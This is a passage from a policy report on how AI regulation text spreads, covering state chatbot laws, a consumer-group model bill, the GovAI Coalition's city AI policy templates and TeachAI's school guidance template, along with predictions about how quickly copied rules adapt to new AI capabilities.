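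The right to sue changes what a violation could cost. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Oregon Legislature Passes Bill Regulating Consumer-Facing Interactive AI* (2026) notes that Oregon's law provides statutory damages, fixed sums a person can win without proving the size of a loss. The law firm Baker Botts, in *Oregon SB 1546* (2026), expects this to push companies to prevent violations instead of responding to them afterward. Nebraska's bill sets civil penalties of at least $1,000 per violation, up to $500,000 per operator. A company would reach that maximum after 500 violations at most, which could happen within minutes on a popular chatbot. The attorney general could also seek actual damages for people harmed by a violation, and the maximum does not appear to limit those damages.

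Several other clauses in LB 1185 would help a company like Google. App stores and search engines do not count as operators merely because they provide access to a chatbot, and a model's developer would not be liable for violations by another company's system. Google runs an app store and a search engine and supplies models to others. Google therefore had an interest in the wording, but so did Apple and Microsoft, and a legislator could think each exemption sensible without any lobbying.

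Not every final law kept the company-friendly text. Tobey and colleagues found that Hawaii's final law is the only one of twelve with no exceptions for business or narrow-purpose chatbots, although Transformer had listed a Hawaii bill among those exempting features within other services. Colorado's enacted law requires companies to use "commercially reasonable" methods to estimate users' ages, as does Georgia's in some circumstances.

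### The consumer groups' model bill

In the *People-First Chatbot Bill*, which three advocacy groups published in January 2026, Winters and colleagues propose much stricter rules. The bill covers every chatbot and protects adults as well as children. It would make a provider liable for any injury its chatbot causes a user, even if the provider took all reasonable care. Providers would also have to assess risks every month and could not use chats to target advertising. Users could sue over violations of the privacy, security and disclosure rules.

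Some of the bill's reused legislative language is easy to recognize. The definition of a "model" repeats most of California's definition of AI, including "engineered or machine-based system" and "explicit or implicit objectives." The age test depends on what a company should know "based on knowledge fairly implied on the basis of objective circumstances," a phrase from the Federal Trade Commission Act. Reuse makes the text familiar to legislators and courts, but the strictest parts, such as liability without fault, which already exists in product liability law, would still be a large change for chatbot companies.

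Consumer Federation of America's *The People-First Chatbot Bill* leaves bracketed blanks for local details, such as the agency in charge, so that a legislator could introduce it with little editing. It reports more than 70 endorsing organizations. The published model lists supporting groups in states including Oregon, Texas and Vermont but no legislative sponsors, and it is unclear which legislators, if any, have introduced it. Maryland's SB 827 would be a reasonable place to look for the model's wording because it restricts the sharing and sale of what users type into chatbots. But a shared subject doesn't establish a connection, and legislators could have taken the same idea from privacy law.

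None of the twelve enacted laws that Tobey and colleagues reviewed goes nearly as far. Most cover only chatbots that can sustain relationships, and the broader ones have exceptions. A model bill can still affect a debate by making other proposals look moderate or by supplying a single amendment, and neither would count as a state adopting the bill.

### The argument over who should write the bills

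Companies defend their role partly by citing their expertise. Jarrell Cook, a Workday lobbyist, told Washington legislators that most of them had not run for office thinking about AI as often as the company does. That is plausible, given how few technical staff most legislatures have. Shavers, a legislator, said cooperating across states helps avoid separate legal regimes that companies would struggle to follow. Senator Steve Padilla, who sponsored California's SB 243, welcomed the state's influence, saying in Tech Policy Press' *States Step In Where Congress Stalls on AI Safeguards for Kids* that "we can set standards" that affect the rest of the country.

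Some child-safety advocates think a weak law can be worse than none. Sam Hiner of the Young People's Alliance told Transformer that legislators would believe they had solved the problem and move on. In Colorado, Cynthia Montoya, whose 13-year-old daughter died by suicide after using chatbots, testified against the state's chatbot bill, HB 26-1263. *When "Child Safety" Protects Big Tech Instead*, by an advocate who testified alongside Montoya, explains that technology companies were pushing similar bills across the country. Hiner's worry is reasonable, since legislators have limited time and may not return to a subject soon. But Colorado shows that a law can change quickly, and NPR's list of at least 75 lawsuits over alleged chatbot harms suggests that pressure on legislators will continue.

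The two sides also disagree about age. Jai Jaisimha of the Transparency Coalition, which advocates for AI rules, calls the narrow wording on minors a "technical loophole" that lets companies ignore what they can probably tell. Bagchi objects that even Hawaii's wording could force companies to verify ages or collect too much data about users' behavior, because Bagchi sees no way to confirm that someone is a minor without invading privacy. This seems overstated for Hawaii's rule, which applies only when a company has actual knowledge or reasonable certainty, because a company that doesn't investigate will usually have neither. The objection is stronger against the Colorado and Georgia laws, which require companies to estimate ages.

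The privacy concern extends beyond industry. *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire*, from the public-interest group Public Knowledge, also warns about unintended effects of child-safety rules. The People-First bill is meant to avoid identity checks by relying on what the circumstances already imply. A company might still have to analyze conversations to meet that standard, and the bill allows this by exempting safety and compliance work from its limits on profiling.

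Advocacy groups and companies both write model bills hoping that legislators will copy them, but in these cases they differed in openness. The People-First bill names its authors and endorsers, so a legislator can discount their arguments accordingly, while Workday marked its draft confidential. Public hearings don't fully make up for such secrecy. Nobody publicly testified against Oregon's bill, according to Troutman Pepper Locke, but the Markup's account of Google's earlier campaign shows that a hearing without opposition may reveal little.

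Lobbying in one state can also affect legislation in states where the lobbyists were never active. San Francisco Public Press reports that technology lobbyists complained to Senator Wiener about early versions of SB 53, California's frontier law. It also reports that late amendments cut the bill's fines, narrowed its whistleblower protections and removed third-party audits. Much of the softened text later appeared in New York and Illinois legislation, although Illinois legislators added an audit requirement.

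## City and county AI policies

Most city AI policies are rules for the city's own employees. The best-known template for them came from public agencies, not lobbyists. In 2023, San José staff asked vendors how their products used data and protected privacy, but the vendors were reluctant to answer. Officials in other cities had the same problem, according to the City of San José's *Government AI Coalition*. Other governments were asking to use San José's guidelines on generative AI, the city's privacy officer, Albert Gehami, recalled in *Cities Co-Creating the Future of AI* (2024), an interview published by SPUR, a Bay Area urban policy group. In November 2023, about 50 agencies attended the first meeting of what became the GovAI Coalition, which published its first templates the following March.

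### What the templates do

The GovAI Coalition's *A Guide to Our Deliverables* (2024) promises "plug-and-play" documents that can take an agency's AI program "from 0 to 90." Five of them do most of the work:

- The AI policy lists eight principles, assigns responsibilities, requires a risk review of AI systems and bans some uses.
- The manual, which later became the AI Governance Handbook, explains how to carry out the review, from risk analysis to monitoring after launch. The GovAI Coalition's *AI Governance Handbook* (2025) also has a checklist to help purchasing staff recognize an AI system.
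- The fact sheet is a form on which a vendor gives a system's technical details, which the coalition compares to nutrition facts.
- The vendor agreement is a contract addendum with ten provisions on matters such as bias, human oversight and auditing. It also makes the vendor keep its fact sheet up to date.
- The incident response plan covers problems such as an AI system that leaks confidential information or keeps producing inaccurate results. It draws on NIST's AI framework and its guide to computer security incidents.

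A city that adopts the policy without the vendor agreement can still refuse to buy from a secretive company, but may have little leverage after signing a contract.

The vendor documents are partly intended to match from one agency to the next. Gehami argues that no single agency is large enough to influence the industry, but that many agencies with the same expectations have some leverage. Matching documents also let a company prepare one fact sheet for hundreds of customers. A city therefore loses more by rewriting the vendor agreement than by rewriting the principles.

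### Filling in the blanks

The GovAI Coalition's *How to start governing & using AI* sets out seven steps:

1. Read the guide to the templates and share it with a senior sponsor.
2. Find people to handle cybersecurity, legal issues, purchasing and technology, plus a volunteer "AI expert," who need not be one yet.
3. Agree on principles with the agency's leaders.
4. Edit the list of prohibited uses.
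5. Give each template to the person who will use it.
6. Set up a working group that meets regularly.
7. Share the finished policy with other agencies.

The first version of the template, the GovAI Coalition's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy*, has square brackets where an agency fills in its name, its officials' titles and its related policies. Margin comments explain the choices. For example, an agency with no chief AI officer can give the job to its privacy or security chief. The prohibited uses are also in brackets, and according to a comment, agencies should replace them with their own list and define each item. The principles have no brackets, so the coalition evidently expected them to vary less than the prohibited uses.

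The GovAI Coalition (2025) later changed its advice on the bans. In slides from August 2025, it told agencies to think about their "red-lines," confirm that no department was already crossing them, and then add them to the list. Bans chosen this way are easy to adopt because nobody has to stop doing anything. They may prevent a bad purchase later, but they are a poor guide to how much a policy changed an agency's behavior.

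Small governments can assign the titles more easily than they can do the work. The coalition's members include Nederland, Colorado, a town of about 1,500 people. According to the slides, one person can hold several of the roles, which is realistic for a town that size. But the employee who wants to buy a tool might then also review it.

### What San José and Sacramento changed

The template, San José's policy and Sacramento's policy all call for AI systems that produce "precise and dependable outcomes for the utility and contexts" of their use, a phrase two cities would be very unlikely to come up with independently. The City of San José's *San Jose AI Policy 1.7.12* (2024) took effect in June 2024, three months after the coalition released its template. San José's own staff had coordinated the drafting, so the City of Sacramento's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026) is better evidence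 that the text spread, although it doesn't credit the coalition.

| | Coalition template, 2024 | San José, 2024 | Sacramento, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited uses | Six examples: covert real-time biometric identification, emotion analysis, fully automated decisions with substantial effects, social scoring, cognitive manipulation, autonomous weapons | All but autonomous weapons | None of the six; bans include using AI to answer job interview questions or "rationalize a law enforcement decision" |
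| Review | AI officer coordinates a risk review | Privacy officer coordinates it | AI officer coordinates it, and a person must check all AI-generated content before use |
| Vendor information | Fact sheet required | Technical documents, such as a fact sheet, at the privacy officer's request | "Technical documentation," with no set form |
| Reporting problems | Staff report harm, with no deadline | Staff report harm within 24 hours | Staff promptly report malfunctions and misleading or discriminatory results |
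| Systems that stop being useful | Agency must stop using them, with exceptions | Same, with a list of points to consider | No such clause |
| Penalty for employees | Up to termination | Up to termination | Up to termination |

Sacramento's drafters kept nearly all of the principles and replaced every ban. Their list deals more with employees' everyday use of chatbots, and a city clerk is much more likely to paste confidential data into a public chatbot than to build a social scoring system. But the policy doesn't specifically rule out emotion analysis or covert face recognition, so whether those are allowed would depend on the risk review. Under the policy, staff may not use AI-generated content as a substitute for human judgment, which partly overlaps with the template's ban on fully automated decisions.

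Sacramento also promises to try to notify unions before introducing AI that could noticeably affect working conditions. That clause refers to California's law on labor relations in local government, so there would be no reason to include it in a national template. Unions may add more local text. In March 2026, San José's largest public-sector union proposed barring the city from using AI to replace workers, according to StateScoop's *San Jose, California, city leaders vote to make AI coalition an independent*. City officials approved an updated AI policy framework the following month, so the 2024 text may be out of date on any of these points.

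None of the three texts gives residents a way to challenge a decision made with AI. Employees can lose their jobs for breaking the rules, but if an AI system wrongly flagged a resident's application, the resident would have to rely on other laws or the city's usual complaint process.

### Old mistakes in a new policy

Sacramento's policy took effect on January 9, 2026, but its drafters seem to have worked from the GovAI Coalition's 2024 template. That template made the chief AI officer responsible for "enterprise digital privacy practices," which sounds like a privacy officer's job. Staff were supposed to report harm to a "CPO," or chief privacy officer, who wasn't on the template's list of roles. The coalition's *AI Policy Template* (2025) fixes both problems by adding a privacy officer and sending reports of harm to the AI officer. Sacramento still makes its AI officer responsible for privacy.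 The city may have wanted one person to do both jobs, but its policy also includes a line about the "privacy practices of AI systems" that the coalition had removed.

The coalition was offering updated templates by August 2025, five months before Sacramento's policy took effect, but Sacramento may have started drafting before then.

Both versions of the template also define "AI system" twice. The opening section defines it as a tool that operates "in whole or in part using AI." The list of terms at the end defines it as anything that "automatically generates outputs" to support or replace human decisions, whether or not it uses AI. A spreadsheet that ranks bids by price could meet the second definition. San José's drafters fixed this by specifying a system that "uses AI to" generate the outputs. Sacramento's drafters kept only the faulty definition, but the error matters less because another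 clause applies the policy to systems "with AI capabilities."

Both cities define "artificial intelligence" as Congress did in 2020, so wording from the OECD's 2019 recommendation now governs what city employees may do. The coalition kept that definition in 2025, even though the OECD had revised its own. It also kept the first definition of an AI system but dropped the footnote crediting President Biden's revoked executive order.

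### Did the bans come from Europe?

The template's bans on social scoring and emotion analysis resemble restrictions in the EU AI Act, but the coalition doesn't mention the Act as a source. The template's footnotes cite only American law, and according to the guide, the coalition aligned its documents with Biden's order, a draft federal budget office memo and NIST's framework.

The wording of two of the bans still suggests a European source, though probably a summary of the Act and not the Act itself. In June 2023 the European Parliament published a web page explaining the proposed law. The page listed "cognitive behavioural manipulation of people or specific vulnerable groups," which is the template's phrase with British spelling, and described social scoring as classifying people by behavior, socioeconomic status or personal characteristics. The template lists the same three criteria in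 the same order, while the Act's ban on social scoring doesn't mention socioeconomic status.

The template's ban on emotion analysis is less clearly borrowed from the EU AI Act. The Act bans AI that infers emotions at work and in schools, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. The template would ban it anywhere in an agency's work, but only when the software uses computer vision. The coalition may have taken the idea from Europe and written its own clause. The ban on autonomous weapons must have another source, because the Act doesn't cover military AI.

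### How many governments have adopted the templates?

In fall 2024, when the coalition had members in more than 300 local governments, Gehami told SPUR that over 100 agencies "have adopted or are in the process of adopting" its materials. There seems to be no newer count of adopters. The figure is hard to interpret because "materials" included both AI policies and information about vendor expectations. It would include an agency that had passed the whole policy, but it might also include one whose purchasing office was still considering the fact sheet. The coalition aimed to have 100 agencies adopt policies or practices based on the templates by March 2025, but a figure that includes unfinished adoptions can't establish whether it met that goal.

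The August 2025 slides list more than 850 agencies and 2,500 individual members. They credit the members with creating policies "based on the templates" but don't give the number of policies. By April 2026 the coalition had over 3,000 members at more than 900 agencies in several countries, according to Government Technology's *San Jose City Council Makes GovAI Coalition a Nonprofit*. An official can join by filling out a form, and membership doesn't commit the agency to anything. The United States alone has nearly 39,000 counties, cities and towns, so even if every member agency adopted the templates, most local governments would still not be using them through the coalition.

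The coalition asks agencies to upload the policies they adopt to its repository. Comparing each of those policies with both versions of the template could produce a better count, though it would still miss cities like Sacramento if they used the template's text without uploading their policies.

On April 7, 2026, San José's city council voted unanimously to turn the coalition into an independent nonprofit. A $150,000 grant from the Packard Foundation supports the change, and other foundations were reluctant to fund the coalition while a government ran it, according to a city memo reported by San José Spotlight. Officials expected nonprofit tax status to take about nine months. In the meantime, the coalition has become a project of the Hopewell Fund, a charity that serves as its legal home, and has advertised for its first executive director, according to Industry Insider — California's *GovAI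 Coalition Looks to Fill New Top Leadership Spot*.

Government officials will still make up the board, but San José will no longer have a guaranteed seat. Volunteers with full-time government jobs have written the templates, so paid staff could probably update them more often. Cities that have already copied the text would still need to notice the updates and adopt them.

### What two reviews of city policies found

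The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, examined public documents from 21 cities and counties. The Benton Institute's *AI in Local Government* summarizes five trends the center found. The policies draw on federal, state and other local guidance, tie AI use to existing law, address risks such as bias, favor public transparency, and call for accountability and human oversight. The first trend supports the idea that local officials borrow, but drawing on guidance can mean anything from reading it to copying it. Maddy Dwyer, a policy analyst at the center, told Route Fifty in *How local governments are keeping AI under control* (2025) that templates like the coalition's can streamline the work. The center has also published an AI checklist for elected officials with the coalition, so it isn't a disinterested judge of the templates.

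Liu (2026), in *How U.S. Cities Are Governing AI*, reviewed 24 documents from major cities for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. Most list principles, and most focus on government's own use of AI, though New York City's law on hiring tools is an exception. Only seven name prohibited uses, fewer than one would expect if most of these cities had adopted the coalition's full template.

The transparency language in the Spokane, Washington, and San José policies comes from the same two-sentence clause in the template. Liu contrasts Spokane's call for AI systems to be "understandable and documented" with San José's call for the public to know about them, but San José's policy has both sentences. If Spokane's drafters dropped the sentence about the public, they made a significant change to a shared text, which is different from two cities developing separate ideas of transparency.

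The template also seems to be behind Nashville's ban on fully automated decisions that don't need "meaningful human oversight" and "may substantially impact residents." The template says "but substantially impact individuals." Adding "may" makes the ban broader, because nobody has to show that a system has had a substantial effect. Long Beach, California, has a seat on the coalition's board but instead bans products by name, including DeepSeek and Otter.ai. Employees can follow such a list without interpreting anything, but the city has to revise it whenever a new product causes concern.

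Neither review measured copied wording, although researchers have done so for school guidance, and neither sample is representative. Liu notes that some cities may not publish their policies and that smaller places are probably underrepresented. The Center for Democracy and Technology also used only public documents. Large cities have more lawyers and technology staff, so they are better able to rewrite a template. If small governments copy more, as smaller cities tended to in the antismoking study, the reviews probably understate copying among the local governments that have policies.

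Smaller governments may also choose a simpler kind of policy. MRSC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policies and Resources for Local Governments*, from a nonprofit that advises local governments in Washington state, directs readers to the coalition's template, but many of the local examples MRSC lists cover only generative AI. The 2024 policy of Puyallup, a city of about 43,000, covers data protection, public records, nondiscrimination and accuracy. MRSC lists the same four subjects in the same order for the 2024 policy of Kirkland, a larger city. One city may have copied the other, or both may have used a third text, but a matching list of subjects is weak evidence of either. A short set of rules for chatbots makes sense for a city with few specialized staff, although it could leave out other kinds of AI, such as software that flags benefit applications for fraud.

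### Chatbots as a source of policy text

Coates' Canons' *Developing and Updating AI Use Policies* (2026), a September post on a University of North Carolina blog about local government law, makes 14 recommendations, the first of which is "Don't just copy and paste." Its author had seen many government AI policies with substantially similar terms, some of them "impractical, illogical, or unnecessary." The post accepts templates as a starting point but advises each government to consider its state's laws and its own staff and tolerance for risk. It also recommends reviewing the policy at least once a year and setting limits on AI agents, a topic that neither version of the coalition's policy template addresses separately.

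The same warning applies to text from chatbots. When asked to write an AI policy for a North Carolina local government, ChatGPT produced 28 sections, many of them redundant. The draft also specified which uses to allow or prohibit and how risky each one was. The coalition leaves these choices in brackets, which shows officials that they have a decision to make. Officials may not notice the decision if a chatbot has already filled it in.

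Chatbots could make policies more alike even if officials never look at one another's work. Chatbots' training data includes many published policies, and two town managers who type similar requests may get similar drafts. A chatbot would then be another kind of common source, and it would be hard to trace because there is no original document to find. The wording would probably match less closely than copied text, since a chatbot can phrase the same answer differently each time.

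A glossary posted by the Oregon Legislature for a task force on AI shows how chatbot text can confuse the record. Dozens of its entries carry the note "ChatGPT generated. Needs verification." Two of them define "algorithmic accountability" in almost the same words, but one cites a California bill from 2021 and the other a federal bill from 2022. ChatGPT probably wrote both definitions, but a reader might conclude that Congress had copied California. Another entry attributes a definition of automated decision systems to New York City's Local Law 49 of 2020, but the city's law on that subject is Local Law 49 of 2018. The Oregon staff were right to label these entries, but somebody could still copy a definition into a bill or policy and leave out the label.

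The North Carolina example is a single draft and the Oregon glossary is a reference list, so neither shows whether chatbots are making policies more uniform. Researchers could test this by asking several chatbots to draft policies for many towns, then checking whether the phrases those drafts share are more common in policies adopted after ChatGPT's release in late 2022 than in earlier ones.

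## State guidance on AI in schools: content and citation analysis

State education departments also have a widely used template, and here researchers have measured the copying. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (Memon, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 1,539 pages of guidance from 35 states and Puerto Rico. Hawaii's document is two pages long and Illinois's is 408. Texas, Florida and New York had no department guidance to include. *Artificial Intelligence and Ethical Concerns* (Adams, Rodgers and colleagues, 2026) compares those three states with California, using a wider range of material, such as executive orders and task force reports.

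### The TeachAI template

The template comes from TeachAI, an initiative led by Code.org (a nonprofit that promotes computer science classes), the testing organization ETS, the International Society for Technology in Education (ISTE), Khan Academy and the World Economic Forum. TeachAI announced it on October 17, 2023, in a press release titled *Schools Now Have Access to AI Guidance Toolkit*. At the time, only Oregon and California had published AI guidance for schools. *AI Guidance for Schools Toolkit* (Yongpradit, Vachatimanont and colleagues, 2023) lists authors from Code.org, three other education organizations and the research center Policy Analysis for California Education (PACE), plus an independent adviser.

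The toolkit's license lets anyone adapt the text for noncommercial use if they credit the source and share their version on the same terms. These terms make copying easier to trace than it is with a confidential draft like Workday's.

Of TeachAI's material, states most visibly copied the *Sample Guidance*, which has seven principles, examples of responsible and prohibited uses, and a promise of annual review. Some of it is quite specific. For example, teachers may not use AI detectors to catch cheating, because the detectors' accuracy is questionable. TeachAI offers the sample as an illustration, "not a definitive model," and marks places where schools may want to refer to their own policies.

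### How the researchers coded the documents

Two researchers answered 30 questions about each document, such as whether it mentions deepfakes. They agreed on 86.3 percent of the answers and settled the rest by discussion. They then had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 5, code the documents as a check. It flagged 145 of the 1,080 answers, and the researchers changed 60 of those. A "yes" means only that a topic appears in the document, whether in one sentence or a whole chapter.

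To find sources, the team searched for web links, the names of known organizations and laws, and mentions of other states, which produced 6,738 matches. Removing links to a state's own website, mentions of products such as ChatGPT, and other irrelevant matches left 5,351 references. Many of these repeated the same source within one document, and merging the repeats left 898 pairs of a state and a source, covering 328 different sources. In this study, a state "cites" a source if its guidance links to it or mentions it at least once, which does not mean the state copied it.

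Thirty-five of the 36 documents cover data privacy, academic integrity and algorithmic bias. New Jersey's, which is three pages long, covers none of the three.

Rasheed's *Policy Landscape of Artificial Intelligence in K-12 Education* (2026) and *The Fragile Edge of Innovation* (2026), by McCune, Zarch and colleagues, also coded similar documents. Both found that states present AI mainly as a risk to manage. Memon and colleagues coded topics, not attitudes, but they noticed a lot of urgent language about preparing students for jobs that use AI. These findings are compatible because the same document can both warn about AI and promote it.

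Rasheed also found that equity gets little attention, while Memon and colleagues found that 86 percent of documents mention equal access to AI. The difference probably comes from counting brief mentions, since only 42 percent of documents discuss rural or underserved districts and 14 percent discuss tribal or Indigenous communities. Rasheed attributes the states' shared vocabulary to policy diffusion. Memon and colleagues trace sources and wording, so they can better identify where some of that vocabulary came from.

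### What Wyoming, West Virginia and Utah copied

Of the 36 documents, 28 cite TeachAI and 29 cite the main federal student privacy law. Memon and colleagues report that TeachAI's template appears word for word in Wyoming's guidance and in adapted form in West Virginia's and Utah's.

The Wyoming Department of Education's *Guidance for Wyoming School Districts on Developing Artificial Intelligence Use Policy* (2024) copies only some passages word for word. It credits TeachAI for its principles and closely follows the statement of purpose in TeachAI's sample, but it adapts its definitions from Washington state's guidance and takes a scale for student AI use from a group of academics. It also includes dozens of questions for districts to answer themselves.

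West Virginia copied more continuous text. Klein (2024) reported in *Districts Are Hungry for AI Guidance. Here's How One State Crafted It* that in January 2024 West Virginia became the third state with guidance. This was less than three months after TeachAI released the toolkit. The current version, the West Virginia Department of Education's *Guidance, Considerations, and Intentions for the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), credits TeachAI and carries the same license. It keeps the seven principles nearly intact but ties several prohibitions to the state's own school policies.

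Utah's text is also close to the sample. Even so, the edits in both states change what schools should do:

| | TeachAI sample | West Virginia, 2025 | Utah draft, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to check in an AI tool's training data | "Diversity" | "Accuracy" | "Diversity" |
| AI that monitors classrooms to hold teachers accountable | Prohibited | Prohibited | No specific ban; AI use must follow privacy laws |
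| AI detectors | Teachers will not use them to catch cheating | Discourages relying on them to decide plagiarism cases | Allows them, with caution |
| Added material | None | AI companion apps | AI agents; AI use on personal devices |

The Utah draft also suggests that AI could scan students' messages on school accounts for signs of distress. The sample doesn't propose this kind of monitoring, which has a different purpose from checking up on teachers.

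West Virginia and Utah both seem to have kept an older version of TeachAI's template. They define AI literacy as including "how to use AI, when to use it, and how it works," while the current sample has a longer description. West Virginia's footnotes show that its drafters retrieved the toolkit in November 2023. The Utah State Board of Education's *Artificial Intelligence Framework for Utah P-12 Education* (2026) gives a retrieval date of January 2024, so parts of the draft were two years old. Memon and colleagues don't say which version of TeachAI's text they used. If they used the current one, their comparison will have missed some copied sentences that TeachAI has since rewritten.

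Utah's wording may spread further, into school district policies. The Utah Legislature's *Title 53G Chapter 7 Part 14 Section 1402* requires districts to adopt an AI policy based on a state model policy and review it at least every two years. If the state bases that model on its framework, TeachAI's voluntary text will become the starting point for these mandatory policies.

### What 6,239 shared phrases means

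Memon and colleagues counted 6,239 shared ten-word phrases and 88 nearly identical sentences, defined as those scoring at least 0.98 on a comparison of embeddings. The phrases overlap, so the first number doesn't show how many separate passages were copied. A copied passage of N words contains N − 9 ten-word phrases, because a new one starts at each word until fewer than ten are left. The 18-word passage that Wyoming's guidance shares with TeachAI's review clause therefore produces nine phrases, and a single passage of 6,248 words would produce all 6,239.

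The count may also include the same text several times. The study's main text describes comparing each state with TeachAI, but its chart captions describe comparing every pair of documents. Utah's draft has the same 18 words as Wyoming's and TeachAI's. Three documents form three pairs, so this one clause would add 27 phrases to a count of all pairs. The 88 sentences could include repeats for the same reason.

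Small edits can sharply reduce the number of matching ten-word phrases. Wyoming repeats a 27-word stretch of TeachAI's statement of purpose but shortens "artificial intelligence (AI)" to "AI" and "generative AI" to "GenAI." An exact copy would have produced 18 matches, but Wyoming's version produces three.

Both totals show that some states reused whole sentences, which researchers have rarely found when comparing AI bills across states. They don't measure the share of a state's guidance that is copied, which would be more useful.

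Other states borrowed in ways that a search for exact phrases may miss. According to the radio station KEYZ, North Dakota officials said they drew their guidance from other states' education agencies and from sites such as Code.org and TeachAI. The process took about eight months, the station reported.

### Whom the states cite

Twenty-one of the 36 jurisdictions cite at least one other, for a total of 61 citations. In 53 of these, the guidance only cites the other state's work in a footnote, reference list or list of resources. The other eight are what Memon and colleagues call explicit adoptions, in which a state takes something specific and says so. Wisconsin, for example, describes material as "borrowed from" Washington, and North Dakota builds on North Carolina's plan for introducing AI. Eight is a minimum, because the method can't count borrowing that a state doesn't acknowledge.

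Most of the citations go to three states that published early: Oregon in August 2023, and North Carolina and Washington in January 2024. Publishing early doesn't fully explain their influence, since California published second and only four states cite it. The paper discloses that one of its authors helped write Washington's guidance. A single author classified the citations between states, so a second coder would have been a useful check.

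On average, two states shared only about one in eight of their combined sources, and states in the same region shared no more than distant ones. About two-thirds of all sources appear in just one state's guidance. The shared sources are mainly federal laws and a few national organizations, which fits Tyler and Gerken's argument that national networks supply much of what states appear to invent.

Sixteen states cite Code.org and 16 cite Digital Promise, another education nonprofit. Both helped write the TeachAI toolkit, and its suggested citation names them and three other organizations. A state that copies that citation into a footnote may therefore seem to rely on several sources when it used only one.

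Outside groups also influence the guidance more through their texts than by helping to draft it. Of the 22 documents that credit contributors, 21 cite a nonprofit but only seven name one as a contributor. Teachers are among the contributors in 15 states and students in five, but no document credits parents.

Memon and colleagues call this reliance on outside expertise "soft" outsourcing and suggest that limited staff and time may explain it. They also cite reporting that technology companies fund Code.org, but think the states' urgency about AI may come more from this outsourcing than from corporate influence. States can also influence outside organizations. West Virginia's education department participates in TeachAI, whose *Guidance for AI in Education* reviews what state agencies had published through January 2025.

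### Does the guidance fit each state?

If states adapt guidance to local needs, those with more rural students, for example, should be more likely to discuss rural schools. Memon and colleagues ran 16 tests of this kind, comparing the topics in each state's guidance with its student population, school spending, internet access and party control of the legislature. Only one difference was statistically significant. States that mention tribal or Indigenous communities had a median Native enrollment of 10.3 percent, compared with 0.4 percent in states that don't.

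That result is unlikely to be a fluke of running many tests (p = .001), but it depends on five documents, from Montana, New Mexico, Oklahoma, Oregon and Wisconsin. Alaska's guidance doesn't discuss tribal communities, although Native students are a larger share of enrollment there than in any of those five states.

The other 15 results are weak evidence that local conditions don't matter, because 36 documents are too few to reliably detect anything but large differences. Even when half the documents discuss a topic and half don't, a test like this has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about one standard deviation, which is large for social research. Many topics divide the documents much less evenly. All but three discuss teacher training, so the test of whether richer states are more likely to discuss it compares 33 documents with three. Median spending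 was about $3,600 per student higher in the states that discuss training, but the difference was far from statistically significant (p = .48).

In states whose guidance discusses rural or underserved schools, Democrats held a median of 62.5 percent of legislative seats, compared with 38.1 percent elsewhere (p = .051, just above the usual cutoff of .05). One result this close to the cutoff is not surprising among 16 tests, but it is a reason not to conclude that party makes no difference.

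### Deepfakes, AI companions and the age of the documents

Half the documents mention deepfakes and 22 percent mention AI companion chatbots. Memon and colleagues write that these mentions are mostly in documents issued or updated in 2026. Their own table supports this for companions, but for deepfakes the pattern is less simple:

| | Mention deepfakes | Mention AI companions |
|---|---|---|
| 9 documents dated 2026 | 8 | 6 |
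| 27 older or undated documents | 10 | 2 |

Documents from 2026 are much more likely to cover both topics, but more than half of those that mention deepfakes are older or undated.

The study can't show that copying an old template leaves guidance out of date, because it doesn't compare how much each state copied with how soon it covered a new topic. A document from 2024 may omit AI companions because few educators were discussing them then, whether or not its drafters used a template. The researchers also examined only the latest version of each document, and 72 percent of the documents have no version history. If a state added a paragraph on deepfakes in 2024 and revised something else in 2026, the paragraph would look two years newer than it is.

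The template may have helped some states address deepfakes. TeachAI's sample prohibits using AI to "manipulate media to impersonate others" for bullying, which covers many deepfakes without using the word. The researchers first recorded Delaware's guidance as not discussing deepfakes, then changed their answer because it contains a sentence very similar to TeachAI's.

West Virginia is the clearest counterexample. Its guidance copies heavily from TeachAI, but its version history shows two updates in the first 14 months. In May 2024 the department replaced "Bard", the old name of Google's chatbot, with "Gemini". In March 2025 it added a section on AI companions that warns of dependency, weaker social skills and poor privacy protection. Of the eight documents that mention companions, only West Virginia's is dated before 2026.

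## What reliance on templates predicts about new AI capabilities

West Virginia's copied school guidance stayed current because somebody in the education department noticed a new kind of product and wrote a section about it. Many governments don't do this, including some that wrote their own rules. Marchant, Allenby and Herkert (2011) called the general difficulty the pacing problem in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*, meaning that technology changes faster than the laws and institutions meant to oversee it.

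Before a rule can cover a new AI capability, officials have to notice the capability, decide that it needs a rule, draft the text, get it approved and wait for it to take effect. A template mainly shortens the drafting. It can also add a delay, because officials who rely on the template for later changes must wait for its authors to revise it and then for their own government's next review. If the authors take a year to cover a new capability and a city reviews its policy every two years, the city waits two years on average and three at worst, assuming the revision is equally likely to come at any point in the city's cycle. A city that writes its own amendment avoids the year of waiting for the template to be revised.

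This reasoning leads to five predictions about responsiveness, meaning how quickly and how well a rule comes to cover a capability that appeared after its wording was drafted. The illustrative numbers are invented.

### Five predictions

Reliance on templates predicts that copied rules will cover the technology that existed when the template was written, even if a government adopts the text years later. The evidence is mixed, because general wording stays relevant longer than lists of products. TeachAI's ban on manipulated media covered many deepfakes without naming them. Lebanon, New Hampshire, released an AI policy in December 2023 that drew heavily on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, according to Route Fifty's *Cities across the US are embracing AI guidelines for local government workers*. The Blueprint came out about two months before ChatGPT, but its principles on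 privacy and notice still made sense for chatbots.

Copies should also lag behind revisions to the source. Suppose 100 cities copy a policy that is later improved, and each year 25 percent of the cities with the old wording review their text and adopt the new version. After three years, about 42 percent (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75) would still have the old wording. If half reviewed their text each year, 12.5 percent would still have it. These figures assume that every city is equally likely to review its policy in any given year. If the same 25 well-staffed cities do all the reviewing, the other 75 will still have the old wording after ten years.

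Individual cases support this prediction. Sacramento's 2026 policy has flaws that the GovAI Coalition had already fixed in its template, and Utah's 2026 draft uses wording from TeachAI that dates from January 2024 or earlier. But nobody seems to have measured the share of adopters that update, so 25 percent could be much too high or too low.

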